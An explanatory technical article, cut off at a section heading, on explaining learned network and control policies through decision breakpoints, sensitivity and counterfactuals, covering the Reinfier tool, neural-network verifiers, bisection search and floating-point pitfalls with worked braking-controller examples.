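# Explaining Learned Controllers through Decision Breakpoints, Sensitivity and Counterfactuals

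## Learned controllers and the questions asked about their decisions

A learned controller is a trained function, usually a neural network, that maps the observed state of a system to an action. Engineers have trained such functions to pick the bit rate of a streamed video, to set the rate at which a computer sends data into a shared network and, in a standard test problem, to balance a pole on a moving cart. Older controllers for these jobs follow hand-written rules, so anyone can look up in the code the threshold at which they switch from one action to another. A learned controller also switches at definite values of its inputs, but nobody chose those values and they do not appear in its code.

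One way to explain a learned controller is to find its decision breakpoints, the input values at which its decision changes. For example, if a braking system starts to brake once the closing speed passes a certain value, that value is a breakpoint. From breakpoints an engineer can work out the range of inputs over which a decision holds, which inputs matter to it, and what slightly different situation would have led to another action. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) presents Reinfier, a software tool that uses breakpoints to answer five kinds of question about a controller.

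### The controller in its loop

Each number in the controller's input is a feature. Pensieve, a controller for video streaming, has 25 features. *Cracking Open the Black Box* (Dethise, Canini and Kandula, 2019) lists them as the amount of video in the buffer, the network throughput and download time for each of the past eight chunks of video, the available sizes of the next chunk, the number of chunks left, and the previous bit rate. Pensieve's action is one of six bit rates, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second, for the next four-second chunk.

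Most controllers like this one are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts the network to increase the expected reward. (Researchers in that field call the controller a policy or an agent.) Pensieve's developers trained it in a simulator that replays recorded network conditions. Its reward adds up the perceived quality of the chunks and subtracts penalties for stalled playback and for jumps in quality. The reward doesn't specify a throughput at which the bit rate should drop, so any switching points in the trained network are a by-product of training it to increase the reward.

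A deployed controller forms a closed loop with the system, because each action changes the next state the controller receives. For example, a high bit rate drains the buffer, and the lower buffer level is part of the next input.

An invented braking controller, small enough to work through by hand, makes this concrete. It reads two features, the gap d to the obstacle ahead and the closing speed v, and computes a score

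N = max(0, 2v − d) − 0.5 · max(0, d − 1).

The controller brakes when its score N is above 0. At d = 3 and v = 1, the first term is max(0, −1) = 0 and the second is 0.5 · 2 = 1. The score is 0 − 1 = −1, so the controller does not brake.

Now suppose the controller runs once a second, with v measured in units of gap per second. Since the car did not brake, a second later the gap is 2, the score is −0.5, and the car again does not brake. After another second the gap is 1, the score is 1, and the car brakes. It reached this state because it had twice not braked. A claim about safety over a whole drive has to account for this history, which an explanation of a single decision leaves out.

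### What counts as a decision

For a controller with a fixed menu of actions, the network typically has one output per action, and the decision is the action with the highest output. Many controllers produce probabilities, however, and Dethise and colleagues describe Pensieve as drawing its bit rate at random according to them. When the choice is random, the odds shift gradually and there is no sharp point at which the decision changes. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (DRL is deep reinforcement learning), report that common practice after training is to take the most probable action every time. Under that rule, the decision has exact breakpoints where two actions tie for the highest output. When the top two outputs are nearly equal, a tiny change in them can change the decision, so a general limit on how fast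 the outputs can vary does not by itself show that a decision is stable.

Other controllers produce a number on a continuous scale. Aurora, which handles congestion on internet connections, reads the last ten values of three network measurements and outputs a relative change in the sending rate. Almost any change in the input will alter such an output at least slightly, so "the same decision" has to be defined. One option is to say that the controller decides the same way at two states x and y if |N(x) − N(y)| ≤ τ, where the tolerance τ is the largest difference the engineer will ignore. Another is to use a threshold, such as zero for Aurora, which separates raising the rate from lowering it.

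The same network can have different breakpoints depending on the convention for what counts as a change in decision. Suppose the gap in the braking example stays at 3 and the speed v rises from 1. With the threshold at zero, the decision changes when v passes 2. If the output were instead the score, say as a braking force, and the engineer set a tolerance of 0.5, the decision would change when v passed 1.75. Yang and colleagues tried four tolerances on Aurora, from 1 down to 0.001, before ranking its features by importance. The ranking hardly depended on the tolerance in the states they examined, but this is not guaranteed for other controllers.

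### Why the weights are not enough

An engineer can print every weight in a neural network, and the braking controller's weights fit on one line. But the weights do not show directly when the controller will act differently, because most of these networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, ·). A ReLU outputs zero until its argument becomes positive. While no unit's argument crosses zero, the whole network is one linear formula. When one crosses, a different linear formula applies.

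The weight on closing speed is 2, the largest in the expression, but it has no effect at d = 3 and v = 1, because 2v − d is negative and the unit outputs zero. As speed increases, the score stays at −1 until v = 1.5, then rises by 2 for each unit of speed and reaches zero at v = 2. Someone who went by the weight would conclude that speed matters most in this situation, and someone who measured the slope of the score at the current state would conclude that it doesn't matter, but neither would learn that the score reaches zero at v = 2.

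Two units allow four on-off patterns, few enough to write out. Mountain Car is a test problem with two features, the position and velocity of a car in a valley. Yang and colleagues trained a network for it with two layers of 256 units, which allows 2⁵¹² patterns in principle. Two features can produce only a small fraction of those patterns, but that is still far too many to inspect by eye.

The obvious alternative is to run the controller on many inputs and see what it does. This finds a good deal but leaves the states between the tested ones unchecked. Zangooei and colleagues point out that an image classifier or similar system can be checked against a labelled data set, whereas in reinforcement learning nobody knows the best action in a given state before training. Somebody who knows the system therefore has to say which action to expect. They also give two practical reasons for wanting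 to know how close a state is to a change of action. Real measurements of loss or delay are noisy, and the noise can push the input across a breakpoint. An attacker can also do this on purpose.

A third option is to replace the network with a readable model. Metis, an earlier system for explaining network controllers, approximates the controller with a decision tree. The explanation then describes the tree, for which Zangooei and colleagues cite a faithfulness of only 84% to the original network. Breakpoint methods query the network directly.

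### Five questions

The questions that Yang and colleagues answer with breakpoints are easiest to state for the braking controller at d = 3, v = 1.

- Decision boundary: which combinations of gap and speed separate braking from not braking?
- Expected direction, which they call intuitiveness examination: does a higher closing speed only ever bring the controller nearer to braking?
- Sensitivity: if the speed reading may be wrong by a stated amount, what is the largest resulting change in the score?
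- Importance: which feature, gap or speed, needs the smaller change before the controller brakes?
- Counterfactual explanation: which state closest to the actual one would have made it brake?

Sensitivity and importance are easy to confuse because both relate changes in the input to changes in the output. Answering a sensitivity question means fixing how far the input may move and measuring the output, whereas answering an importance question means fixing what counts as a change in the output and measuring how far the input has to move. The breakpoint for sensitivity is a bound on the output, while for the other questions it is usually a feature value or a distance from one.

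### From counterfactuals to breakpoints

These questions were asked before anyone proposed answering them together. For the counterfactual question, Yang and colleagues cite Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017). *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* dealt with automated decisions and European data-protection law. Its method starts from an actual input, specifies an output different from the one that input received, and looks for the closest input that would have produced it. The explanation refers only to inputs and outputs, so the person receiving it doesn't need to inspect the model's weights. Applied to a controller, the method can also help find attacks, because the smallest change that flips a decision is often also the attack that takes the least effort.

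In 2019, Dethise and colleagues applied explanation tools to Pensieve, a network controller. They ran it over its set of test recordings, collected its output probabilities at every step, and compared its behaviour with what people who know video streaming would expect. To estimate how much each feature contributed, they used LIME, which fits a linear approximation to the network around one decision and treats the coefficients as feature weights. They warned that such a fit is local and can be noisy, and they checked it by replacing the low-weight features with their average values, which made little difference to Pensieve's decisions. Without a check, such a fit can mislead. In the braking example, a linear fit to states close to d = 3, v = 1 would give speed a weight of zero and would not show that the controller brakes once v passes 2.

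Two years later, Dethise, Canini and Narodytska turned to verification in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, using programs that either prove a claim for every input in a set or find an input that violates it. They reported that they could establish a network's resilience to adversarial input changes within minutes, and could prove properties previously based on educated guesses.

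Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a Unified Framework for Verifying and Interpreting Learning-Based Networking Systems*, then used similar machinery for explanation. By Yang and colleagues' account their system, UINT, was the first to express several interpretability questions as formulas for an SMT solver. (SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories; the solver looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints, or shows that there are none.) For the braking controller one such formula could be

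2.5 ≤ d ≤ 3.5, 0.5 ≤ v ≤ 1.5, N(d, v) > 0.

No pair of values satisfies it. Even in the most dangerous corner, at d = 2.5 and v = 1.5, the score is −0.25, so the controller does not brake anywhere in that box.

Different questions need different formulas, which Yang and colleagues think UINT handles poorly. In their comparison, UINT needs a completely separate solution for each problem, handles only robustness properties (claims that a decision survives small disturbances of the input), and depends on a single solver. The comparison deserves some caution because it comes from a rival and appears in a table of Reinfier's advantages. On the two counterfactual questions about Aurora that both tools could handle, their answers agreed to within rounding, which gives no sign that UINT's answers were wrong. The case for Reinfier therefore rests on handling more kinds of questions and reusing the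 same approach across them.

Reinfier replaces the separate solutions with one procedure. The user writes a claim with a number left unspecified, for instance "at a gap of 3, the controller does not brake at any closing speed up to s". The tool tries values of s, checks each claim with an existing verifier, and records the value at which the result changes from proven to refuted. For the braking controller, this happens at s = 2. To ask about importance or sensitivity, the user changes the claim and the unspecified number, and the tool runs the same search.

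Yang and colleagues concede that the search can be slow, but say that once it has found the breakpoints, answering an array of questions takes only seconds. This seems overstated. Their sensitivity claim does not specify the output value, and their importance claim does not specify the size of the disturbance, so the breakpoints found for one question do not necessarily answer the other. The five questions share a search method, but an engineer who wants all five answers should expect to run more than one search.

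Zangooei and colleagues have since objected to methods that start from a fixed state. They include UINT among the methods that check one point at a time, where each check gives assurance only around that point and a person must choose the points. Their tool, diffRL, compares two runs of the same controller, at x and at a slightly shifted x + s, for every state x in an operating range. The objection applies only partly to Reinfier. Its safety claims can allow each feature to take any value in an interval, but its sensitivity and importance results describe only the surroundings of one given state. The ranking may differ for the same controller at another gap or speed.

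## How a claim about a controller is proved or refuted

A search for breakpoints consists of many separate checks, each on one exact claim about the controller. Researchers call such a claim a property, and Yang and colleagues write it as

for every x, P(x) ⇒ Q(N(x)),

where x is an input and N(x) is the controller's output. The precondition P picks out the inputs that the claim covers, and the conclusion Q is the condition that the output has to meet for all of them. For the braking controller, P could be "the gap d is between 2.5 and 3.5 and the closing speed v is between 0.5 and 1.5". Q could be "the score is at most 0", which means that the controller does not brake.

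A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a property by searching for a counterexample, an input that meets the precondition but breaks the conclusion. Dethise and colleagues give a solver three conditions to satisfy together: x meets the precondition, y is the network's output for x, and y breaks the conclusion. The property is falsified if the solver finds such an x, and proven if it shows that none exists. A verifier returns "unknown" when it runs out of time or its method is too coarse to decide.

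*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. A program that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless.

The precondition also needs care, because a network accepts any numbers as input, including ones that cannot occur, such as a video buffer fuller than its capacity. Dethise and colleagues add limits on the inputs as extra constraints, which excludes impossible counterexamples and speeds up the search. Their method can also infer these limits from a data set by taking the smallest and largest recorded values of each feature. A proof that relies on inferred limits does not cover states outside the recorded range, which may be the ones an engineer worries about most.

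### Bounds and cases

The way to prove a property with the least computation is to bound the output for the whole input set at once. In the braking example, the set contains every state with d within 0.5 of 3 and v within 0.5 of 1. Since v is at most 1.5 and d is at least 2.5, 2v − d is at most 0.5, and so is the output of the first ReLU. The second ReLU receives d − 1, which is at least 1.5, so the formula subtracts at least 0.75. The score is therefore at most 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which proves that the controller does not brake in any of these states.

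If both ranges are widened to ±0.6, the same steps give an upper bound of 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. This alone does not refute the property, because the bound can be higher than any score the controller produces. The verifier must also find an input that violates the property. At d = 2.4 and v = 1.6, the score is 0.1, so the controller brakes and the property is refuted.

The bound was exact in this case because both terms reach their worst values at the same corner of the box, which often doesn't happen. For example, a network that computes max(0, x) − max(0, x) for x between 0 and 1 always outputs 0. Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately between 0 and 1, so it shows only that the difference lies between −1 and 1. A verifier that relies on these bounds cannot prove that the output is at most 0.5, although this is true.

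One remedy is to split the input range into pieces. The upper bound on the difference is 0.5 on both [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1], so two pieces are enough to prove that the output is at most 0.5. Proving that it is at most 0.01 takes a hundred pieces, and no finite number proves that it is at most 0. Another remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of ranges. Both units output x on [0, 1], so the difference is x − x = 0.

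Carrying exact formulas works only if the verifier knows which formula applies. If x could be anywhere from −1 to 1, the ReLU might be on or off, and the verifier has to treat the two cases separately. In the ±0.6 braking box, d − 1 is always positive, so only the first unit needs splitting:

- If 2v ≤ d, the score is −0.5(d − 1), which is at most −0.7.
- If 2v > d, the score is 2v − 1.5d + 0.5, which reaches 0.1 at d = 2.4, v = 1.6.

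When every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the problem is an ordinary linear one. Dethise and colleagues give each ReLU a variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and a general-purpose solver splits the problem into these cases. Pensieve's last layer, which turns outputs into probabilities, is not piecewise linear, but it preserves their order, so the solver can find the most probable bit rate by comparing the outputs before that layer.

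Many verifiers combine bounds with case splitting in a procedure called branch and bound. They first compute bounds for the whole input set. If these do not settle the property, they split on an undecided ReLU or on the range of an input, and compute tighter bounds for each part. The verifier stops splitting a part once its bounds settle the property there, so it can often avoid checking most of the possible on-off patterns.

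### Claims about several steps

Each property so far concerns a single decision. To check a claim about a whole drive, the verifier also needs one copy of the network per step and a model of the system, which gives the possible next states for each state and action. The model links the copies by relating the state and action at one step to the input of the next copy.

In an example script by Yang and colleagues, each feature rises by at most 0.5 per step if the action is positive and otherwise falls by at most 0.5. This model does not specify the exact next state, so a proof holds for every system whose changes stay within those limits. However, a counterexample may be a run the real system never produces. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their tool cannot by itself handle random behaviour or an unknown environment when a claim covers several steps.

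Bounded model checking searches all runs of up to k steps for a violation. Suppose the car's brakes act one second after the controller's command. On the drive from d = 3 and v = 1, the controller brakes after two steps, at a gap of 1, but the car covers one more unit and the gap reaches 0. Bounded model checking therefore proves "the gap stays above 0" for k = 2 and refutes it for k = 3. If the brakes instead stopped the car at once, it would halt at a gap of 1 and the property would hold for every k. Bounded model checking could confirm this for any chosen number of steps, but not for all time.

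A method called k-induction can sometimes prove that a property holds for runs of any length. It does so if two checks succeed. The start check is that the property holds for the first k states of every run. The step check is that whenever the property has held for k states in a row, beginning anywhere, it also holds in the next state.

For example, a car starts at a gap of 3 and approaches at speed 1 until it brakes, which stops it instantly. The claim is that the gap stays between 1 and 3. With k = 1 the step check fails, because at a gap of 1.9 the controller does not brake and the next gap is 0.9. This car never has a gap of 1.9, but the step check considers every gap in the permitted range. With k = 2 the check still fails, because of the sequence 2.9, 1.9, 0.9. With k = 3 that sequence would have to begin at 3.9, which is outside the range, so the proof succeeds. A larger k excludes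 more unreachable states but requires more copies of the network.

Reachability analysis follows sets of states forward instead of searching for a bad run. If the car starts at a gap of 3 with a speed anywhere from 0.95 to 1.05, its gap is between 1.95 and 2.05 after one second and between 0.9 and 1.1 after two. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, the safety claim is proven for the period examined. However, separate ranges for gap and speed include impossible pairs. After two seconds they allow a gap of 1.1 at speed 1.05, although a car at that speed would be at 0.9. Such errors can build up from step to step, so tools use shapes that preserve some of the relations between features. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, CORA, which can check whether a controlled car keeps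 a safe distance over a period of time.

These are all safety properties, which hold if something bad never happens. A liveness property holds if something good eventually happens, such as a car reaching its destination. A finite run can refute a safety property, but it usually cannot refute a liveness property, because the good event might still happen later. The exception is when a deterministic controller and system return to an earlier state without having reached the goal, which refutes the liveness property because they will repeat the same steps forever.

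Yang and colleagues' example script for liveness excludes runs whose last state equals an earlier one, then requires the desired action in at least one of the k steps. An engineer who proves this would still have to rule out the looping runs separately.

### The cost of an answer

Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, and each further step adds another copy of all the units. One copy of the braking controller has at most four on-off patterns, and three copies have up to 64. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) notes that exact verification is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network and property. This means roughly that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but the running time of every known method for finding one, or ruling one out, grows explosively in the worst case.

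Practical cases are often much easier than the worst case. In the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on machines of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 properties on 467 networks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, runs branch and bound on graphics processors. It proved 1,982 of the properties and refuted 1,182, or 94 percent in total.

Several benchmarks involve controllers or similar networks. For four of them, the table compares the winner with NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University that came fifth.

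| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Properties | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Settled by NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advice to avoid aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 177 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| Stability of a quadrotor controller (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 9 |
| Computer systems, including video bit rates (NN4Sys) | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 194 | 31 |

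A network's size does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The quadrotor network is tiny, but it includes a model of the quadrotor's motion, and NNV settled only 9 of its 80 properties. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The choice of tool can matter more than the size of the network, although the comparison somewhat favours the winner, α,β-CROWN, because its developers proposed both the quadrotor and the computer-systems benchmarks.

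Verification times also vary. Verifying the aircraft properties originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each property. On the first 45 properties, all true, the third-placed tool PyRAT took 1 to 3 seconds each, while NNV took 19 to 98 seconds and left one unsettled. On a harder set of 60 properties of image classifiers, many chosen because they had taken a long time before, α,β-CROWN settled 38.

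A time-out is not evidence for or against a claim. Suppose a verifier proves that the braking controller does not brake at a gap of 3 for any speed up to 1.8, refutes the same claim for 2.2, and times out on every value between. The explanation should give the breakpoint as somewhere between 1.8 and 2.2. Counting the time-outs as refutations would put the breakpoint at 1.8, so the controller would seem to brake at a lower speed than it does. Counting them as proofs would put it at 2.2, although the controller already brakes at speeds just below that. Time-outs are most likely near a breakpoint, because the claim is only just true or false there and the verifier needs very tight bounds to decide it.

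### Rounding errors

A proof about a formula may not hold for the program that computes it. At d = 1.8 and v = 1.1, the braking score is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so by the formula the controller does not brake. But a computer using standard 64-bit numbers stores 1.8 and 1.1 with tiny errors, so the program computes a score of about 10⁻¹⁶, which is above 0, and brakes.

Dethise and colleagues ran their solver to a precision of 10⁻⁸ and considered errors of that order negligible. This is reasonable when a property holds by a wide margin, such as the −0.25 in the braking example, but less so near a breakpoint, where the margin shrinks towards zero.

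The problem also affects networks that nobody designed to trigger it. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, took an already trained network and found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's claims of robustness. Claims about whether an output rises or falls with an input can fail too. Manino and colleagues give the example of x/(|x| + 1), a function that some networks use in place of a ReLU. In exact arithmetic it never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to about 0.9374999.

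The result can even depend on the order of addition. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Different hardware and software add numbers in different orders. Szász and colleagues built image classifiers that behave normally under one order or precision and wrongly under another, and every verifier they tested missed at least one of the planted faults. A proof about the exact formula therefore gives little protection if the network comes from someone untrustworthy. Because the faults were planted, their experiment doesn't show that proofs about ordinary controllers often fail.

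Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. An engineer can check a falsified result by running the counterexample on the deployed controller. There is no equally simple test for a proven result, and Ladner and colleagues list having tools output their proofs as a long-term goal.

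The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. The input must now meet the precondition exactly, and they recompute the output with one fixed program. If the output falls short of violating the conclusion by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against a tool that reported the property as proven. Contradictory answers can therefore both earn points. On 50 properties of an adaptive cruise control system, α,β-CROWN reported 34 as proven, while two other tools each falsified 17. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one property received both answers, yet no tool lost points. The tolerance would explain this, but the published results do not show the cause.

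A more direct approach is to verify the program code, including how it rounds numbers. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, ranging from single functions to whole networks. On average, the tools gave correct answers for 11 percent and wrong answers for 3 percent, so this approach is not yet practical.

Szász and colleagues suggest restricting the deployment instead. If the precision, the rounding rules and the order of operations are fixed and known, a verifier can compute its bounds in the same order, and those bounds hold for the deployed network. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which can keep rounding errors within a known limit. Both options suit a controller on one known chip better than software that must run on many machines.

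## How the search for breakpoints works

A template is a property with one or more numbers left open as parameters, such as the s in "at a gap of 3, the controller does not brake at any closing speed up to s". Setting s to 1.8 turns this template into an ordinary property.

The idea predates learned controllers. *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) traces it to William Chan, in whose method users wrote a logical formula with a placeholder and an algorithm searched for the conditions that make the formula true. Yang and colleagues apply the idea to neural networks. In their tool Reinfier, each number left open has a range and a precision, the smallest difference the search has to resolve.

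### Two kinds of breakpoint

A breakpoint of the decision is an input value at which the action changes, while a breakpoint of a template is a parameter value at which the verifier's result changes between proven and falsified. For the braking controller at a gap of 3, both breakpoints are 2, because the template above covers a single gap and every speed up to s.

The template's breakpoint and the controller's braking threshold differ when the claim covers more states. One example is the claim "at any gap from 2 to 4, the controller does not brake at any closing speed up to s". At gaps of 1 or more, the controller brakes once the closing speed v exceeds 0.75d − 0.25, where d is the gap, so the threshold rises from 1.25 at a gap of 2 to 2.75 at a gap of 4. One braking state is enough to refute the claim, so the template's breakpoint is 1.25, less than half the threshold at a gap of 4.

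A parameter can also be a bound on the output, in which case it corresponds to no input value. Yang and colleagues give the example of a controller whose output should be positive whenever its input is positive. If the verifier refutes this, the search can look for the highest number a such that the output always stays above a. In their example, a rises from −5 early in training to −2 later, so the controller is closer to the required behaviour but has not reached it.

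### Stepping and halving

Reinfier's search procedure is called FindBreakpoints. With one open parameter, it works as follows:

1. Query the verifier with the parameter at the lower end of its range, then at the upper end.
2. If the two answers differ, query the verifier at the midpoint.
3. Move one end of the range to the midpoint, choosing the end that gave the same answer.
4. Keep halving until the range is narrower than the precision, then record a breakpoint.

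This method is called bisection, and it needs far fewer queries than trying every value. For Aurora, Yang and colleagues searched several ranges from 1 to 100. At a precision of 0.01, such a range contains 9,900 steps, so trying every value takes about 9,900 queries. Bisection needs 14 halvings, since 13 would leave an interval about 0.012 wide and 14 leave one about 0.006 wide. The two queries at the ends of the range bring the total to 16. If each query took ten seconds, the step-by-step search would take more than a day and bisection less than three minutes.

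Reinfier also has a step-by-step version, linear search, which records a breakpoint wherever the answer differs from the one before. A third version, iterative search, multiplies the parameter by a fixed factor until the answer changes, then switches to linear search or bisection. This helps when the breakpoint is close to the lower end of the search range. If the breakpoint is at 1.3 and the search doubles from 1, the answer changes at 2, and seven halvings of the range from 1 to 2 finish the search. Iterative search can't start from 0, because 0 times any factor is still 0.

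Sometimes the range contains no breakpoint because the engineer chose too small a range. In the output example, Yang and colleagues would first search values of *a* between −10 and 0. If they found no breakpoint, they would widen the range to between −40 and 0, and keep widening it until they found one.

When a template has several parameters, FindBreakpoints puts all but the last on a grid and bisects the last one at each grid point. Suppose the template is "at a gap of g, the controller does not brake at any closing speed up to s", and g runs from 1 to 5 in steps of 1. The search finds s = 0.5, 1.25, 2 and 2.75 for gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4. It does not test a gap of 5 because the loop stops before the upper end. These four points lie on the boundary between braking and not braking. Each extra parameter multiplies the number of bisections. Two outer parameters with 100 values each would need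 10,000 bisections, or 160,000 queries at 16 queries per bisection.

Bisecting the parameters one after another takes less computation. *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties* describes an earlier tool that does this and notes that doing so implicitly favours one parameter over the others. The braking controller example shows why. The claim is "at every gap of at least g, the controller does not brake at any closing speed up to s", with g between 1 and 4 and s between 0 and 3. The engineer wants g small and s large, so that the claim covers as many states as possible.

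- Starting with s, at g = 4, gives s = 2.75. After that, g cannot go below 4.
- Starting with g, at s = 0, gives g = 1. After that, s cannot go above 0.5.

Both results are correct, but each is only one point on the boundary, and the order of the search decided which one.

### Using the counterexample

When a claim fails, FindBreakpoints uses the counterexample to skip part of the range. Suppose a congestion controller should lower its sending rate when r, the ratio of packets sent to packets received, is high. The template is "for all r from p to 100, the controller lowers its rate". The verifier refutes it for p = 30 and returns a counterexample with r = 60. The claim must fail for every p up to 60, because all of those ranges include r = 60, so the lower end of the search can move to 60 instead of 30.

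The same reasoning works for distances. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) uses bisection to find the smallest change to an image that makes a network misread a handwritten digit. The upper end of the search range is the distance to the closest misread image found so far. The first such image comes from a fast attack that needs no verifier, because starting close reduces the number of slow verifier queries. The search stops when the range is narrower than 0.001.

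The published pseudocode for FindBreakpoints records the last property tested, which can be far from the breakpoint after a jump. For example, the first midpoint between 1 and 100 is 50.5. If the verifier refutes the property tested there with a counterexample at r = 99.995, the remaining range is narrow enough for the search to stop, and the algorithm records 50.5 although the breakpoint lies above 99.995. The pseudocode also records a result when both ends gave the same answer and the search found no change. A more general version in the appendix records a result only when the answer differs from the previous one. A simpler fix for an engineer implementing the algorithm is to report the final range with the answer at each end.

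The search also needs a rule for time-outs. In the main pseudocode, an "unknown" at the midpoint matches neither end, so neither end moves and the loop would repeat the same query. When Carlini and colleagues measured distance by the largest change to any pixel, only 38 of 90 searches finished for an ordinary network with fewer than 100 hidden units. For the others, they reported the smallest distance found before the time-out. This distance is an upper limit on the breakpoint, which could lie anywhere between it and the largest distance already proven safe. To narrow the range further, a search could try values on either side of the midpoint that timed out.

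### When bisection is safe

After each query, bisection discards part of the range. This is safe only if the discarded part contains no breakpoint, and a theorem by Yang and colleagues shows when an engineer can rely on that. Suppose the property P ⇒ Q is true for a network. Then P′ ⇒ Q′ is also true if the precondition P′ covers only inputs that P covers and the conclusion Q′ allows every output that Q allows. Any input in P′ is also in P, so its output meets Q and therefore Q′.

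In a nested template, the property can only become easier to satisfy as the parameter moves in one direction. "For all r from p to 100" is nested because raising p only removes inputs from the precondition. As p rises, the answer can change from falsified to proven but never back, so there is at most one breakpoint. The range contains a breakpoint exactly when its two ends give different answers, and each halving keeps that breakpoint within the remaining range.

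All of this holds however erratic the controller is, because it doesn't depend on the network's formula. For the same reason, we can't learn anything about the controller from tests of expected direction, which count breakpoints, when the template is nested.

Many useful templates are nested. For example, the claim that the decision stays the same for all inputs within a distance ε of the current state gets harder to satisfy as ε grows, and the claim that the output stays above a gets harder to satisfy as a grows. The templates "the controller does not brake at x = p" and "the controller does not brake anywhere within 0.1 of p" are not nested, because moving p adds new inputs as well as removing old ones.

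Nesting also lets a verifier reuse its work. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* that most verifiers solve each query in a sequence from scratch. Their method records combinations of on and off ReLUs that the verifier has ruled out. These combinations remain impossible in any later query whose input set and set of forbidden outputs lie within those of the earlier query.

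In the braking example, d − 1 is positive in every state with d within 0.6 of 3 and v within 0.6 of 1, so the second ReLU is always on in that box and in any smaller box around the same state. In a box that extends 2.1 in each direction, d can be as low as 0.9, so the ReLU can be off. The verifier can therefore reuse facts from larger boxes but not from smaller ones. During bisection over a distance, it tests both larger and smaller boxes, so it can reuse only some of its earlier work.

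Elsaleh and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, including finding the largest distance at which a decision holds. The best speedup was 1.9 times. This is useful because Yang and colleagues name this kind of reuse as one remedy for their long verification times. But the choice of template matters more, since it can mean the difference between 9,900 queries and 16.

### What a search can miss

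A controller with just two ReLUs is enough to defeat bisection. Let x run from 0 to 10, and let the controller brake when

N(x) = 0.1 − max(0, x − 4.15) − max(0, 4.15 − x)

is above 0. This happens only between 4.05 and 4.25. Suppose an engineer uses the template "the controller does not brake at x = p". At p = 0 and p = 10 the claim is true, so the two ends agree and bisection never starts. Linear search in steps of 0.5 tests 4.0 and 4.5 and misses the braking interval as well. Steps of 0.1 find it, because the controller brakes at 4.1 and 4.2.

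| Claim | Breakpoints from 0 to 10 | Bisection over the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| It does not brake at x = p | 4.05 and 4.25 | Never starts |
| It does not brake within 0.1 of p | 3.95 and 4.35 | Never starts |
| It does not brake anywhere from 0 to p | 4.05 | Finds 4.05 |
| It does not brake anywhere from p to 10 | 4.25 | Finds 4.25 |

The last two templates are nested, and each of their queries covers a whole interval. The verifier has to account for every value in that interval, so the searches cannot skip over the braking region, however narrow it is. Together, the two searches take about 24 queries at a precision of 0.01. They locate the first and last braking values but do not show whether the controller brakes everywhere between them. In this example, a further query on the interval from 4.06 to 4.24 would determine that.

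Bisection can also fail less visibly, by finding one breakpoint and missing others. Suppose the controller also brakes whenever x is above 8. The controller's decisions at the two ends now differ, so the search starts. The controller does not brake at the midpoint of 5, which matches the lower end, so the search discards everything below 5 and converges on 8. This is a real breakpoint, but an engineer who took it as the only one would think the controller never brakes below 8.

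Linear search with single points is sure to hit a braking region only if the region is wider than the step, and the engineer rarely knows this width in advance. It is better to have the verifier check a window around each point, with each window reaching the next. With centres 0.5 apart and windows that extend 0.25 to each side, 21 queries cover the whole range from 0 to 10. The window around 4.0 runs from 3.75 to 4.25, so the verifier finds the braking region that single points at the same spacing missed.

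Yang and colleagues used moving windows in two of their maps of Aurora to test whether the output near a moving point stays close to a fixed original output. The claim holds in a middle zone of the map and fails in a zone on each side. On a line across all three zones, both ends give "falsified", so bisection would miss the middle zone. The windows extended 0.005 in each direction, so only a grid with steps of at most 0.01 leaves no gaps. Such a grid would require about 60,000 queries for the map that covered a latency ratio from 1.5 to 2.5 and a send ratio from 6 to 12.

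Random sampling avoids the verifier's computation but gives no guarantee. With 100 random values of x between 0 and 10, the chance of missing the braking interval is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. That chance gets much higher with more features. If a braking region takes up 2 percent of the range of each of three features, it fills only 8 millionths of the space, and an engineer would need 125,000 random states on average to hit it once.

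A guided search does better because it follows the network's slope towards a changed decision. In experiments by Carlini and colleagues, the fast attack found misread images at distances on average about 12 percent above the proven minimum. In many cases, however, the closest misread image was 30 or 40 percent nearer than the one the attack had found. A guided search can therefore show that a breakpoint lies within a certain distance, but it cannot rule out a closer one.

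### Tracing every linear piece

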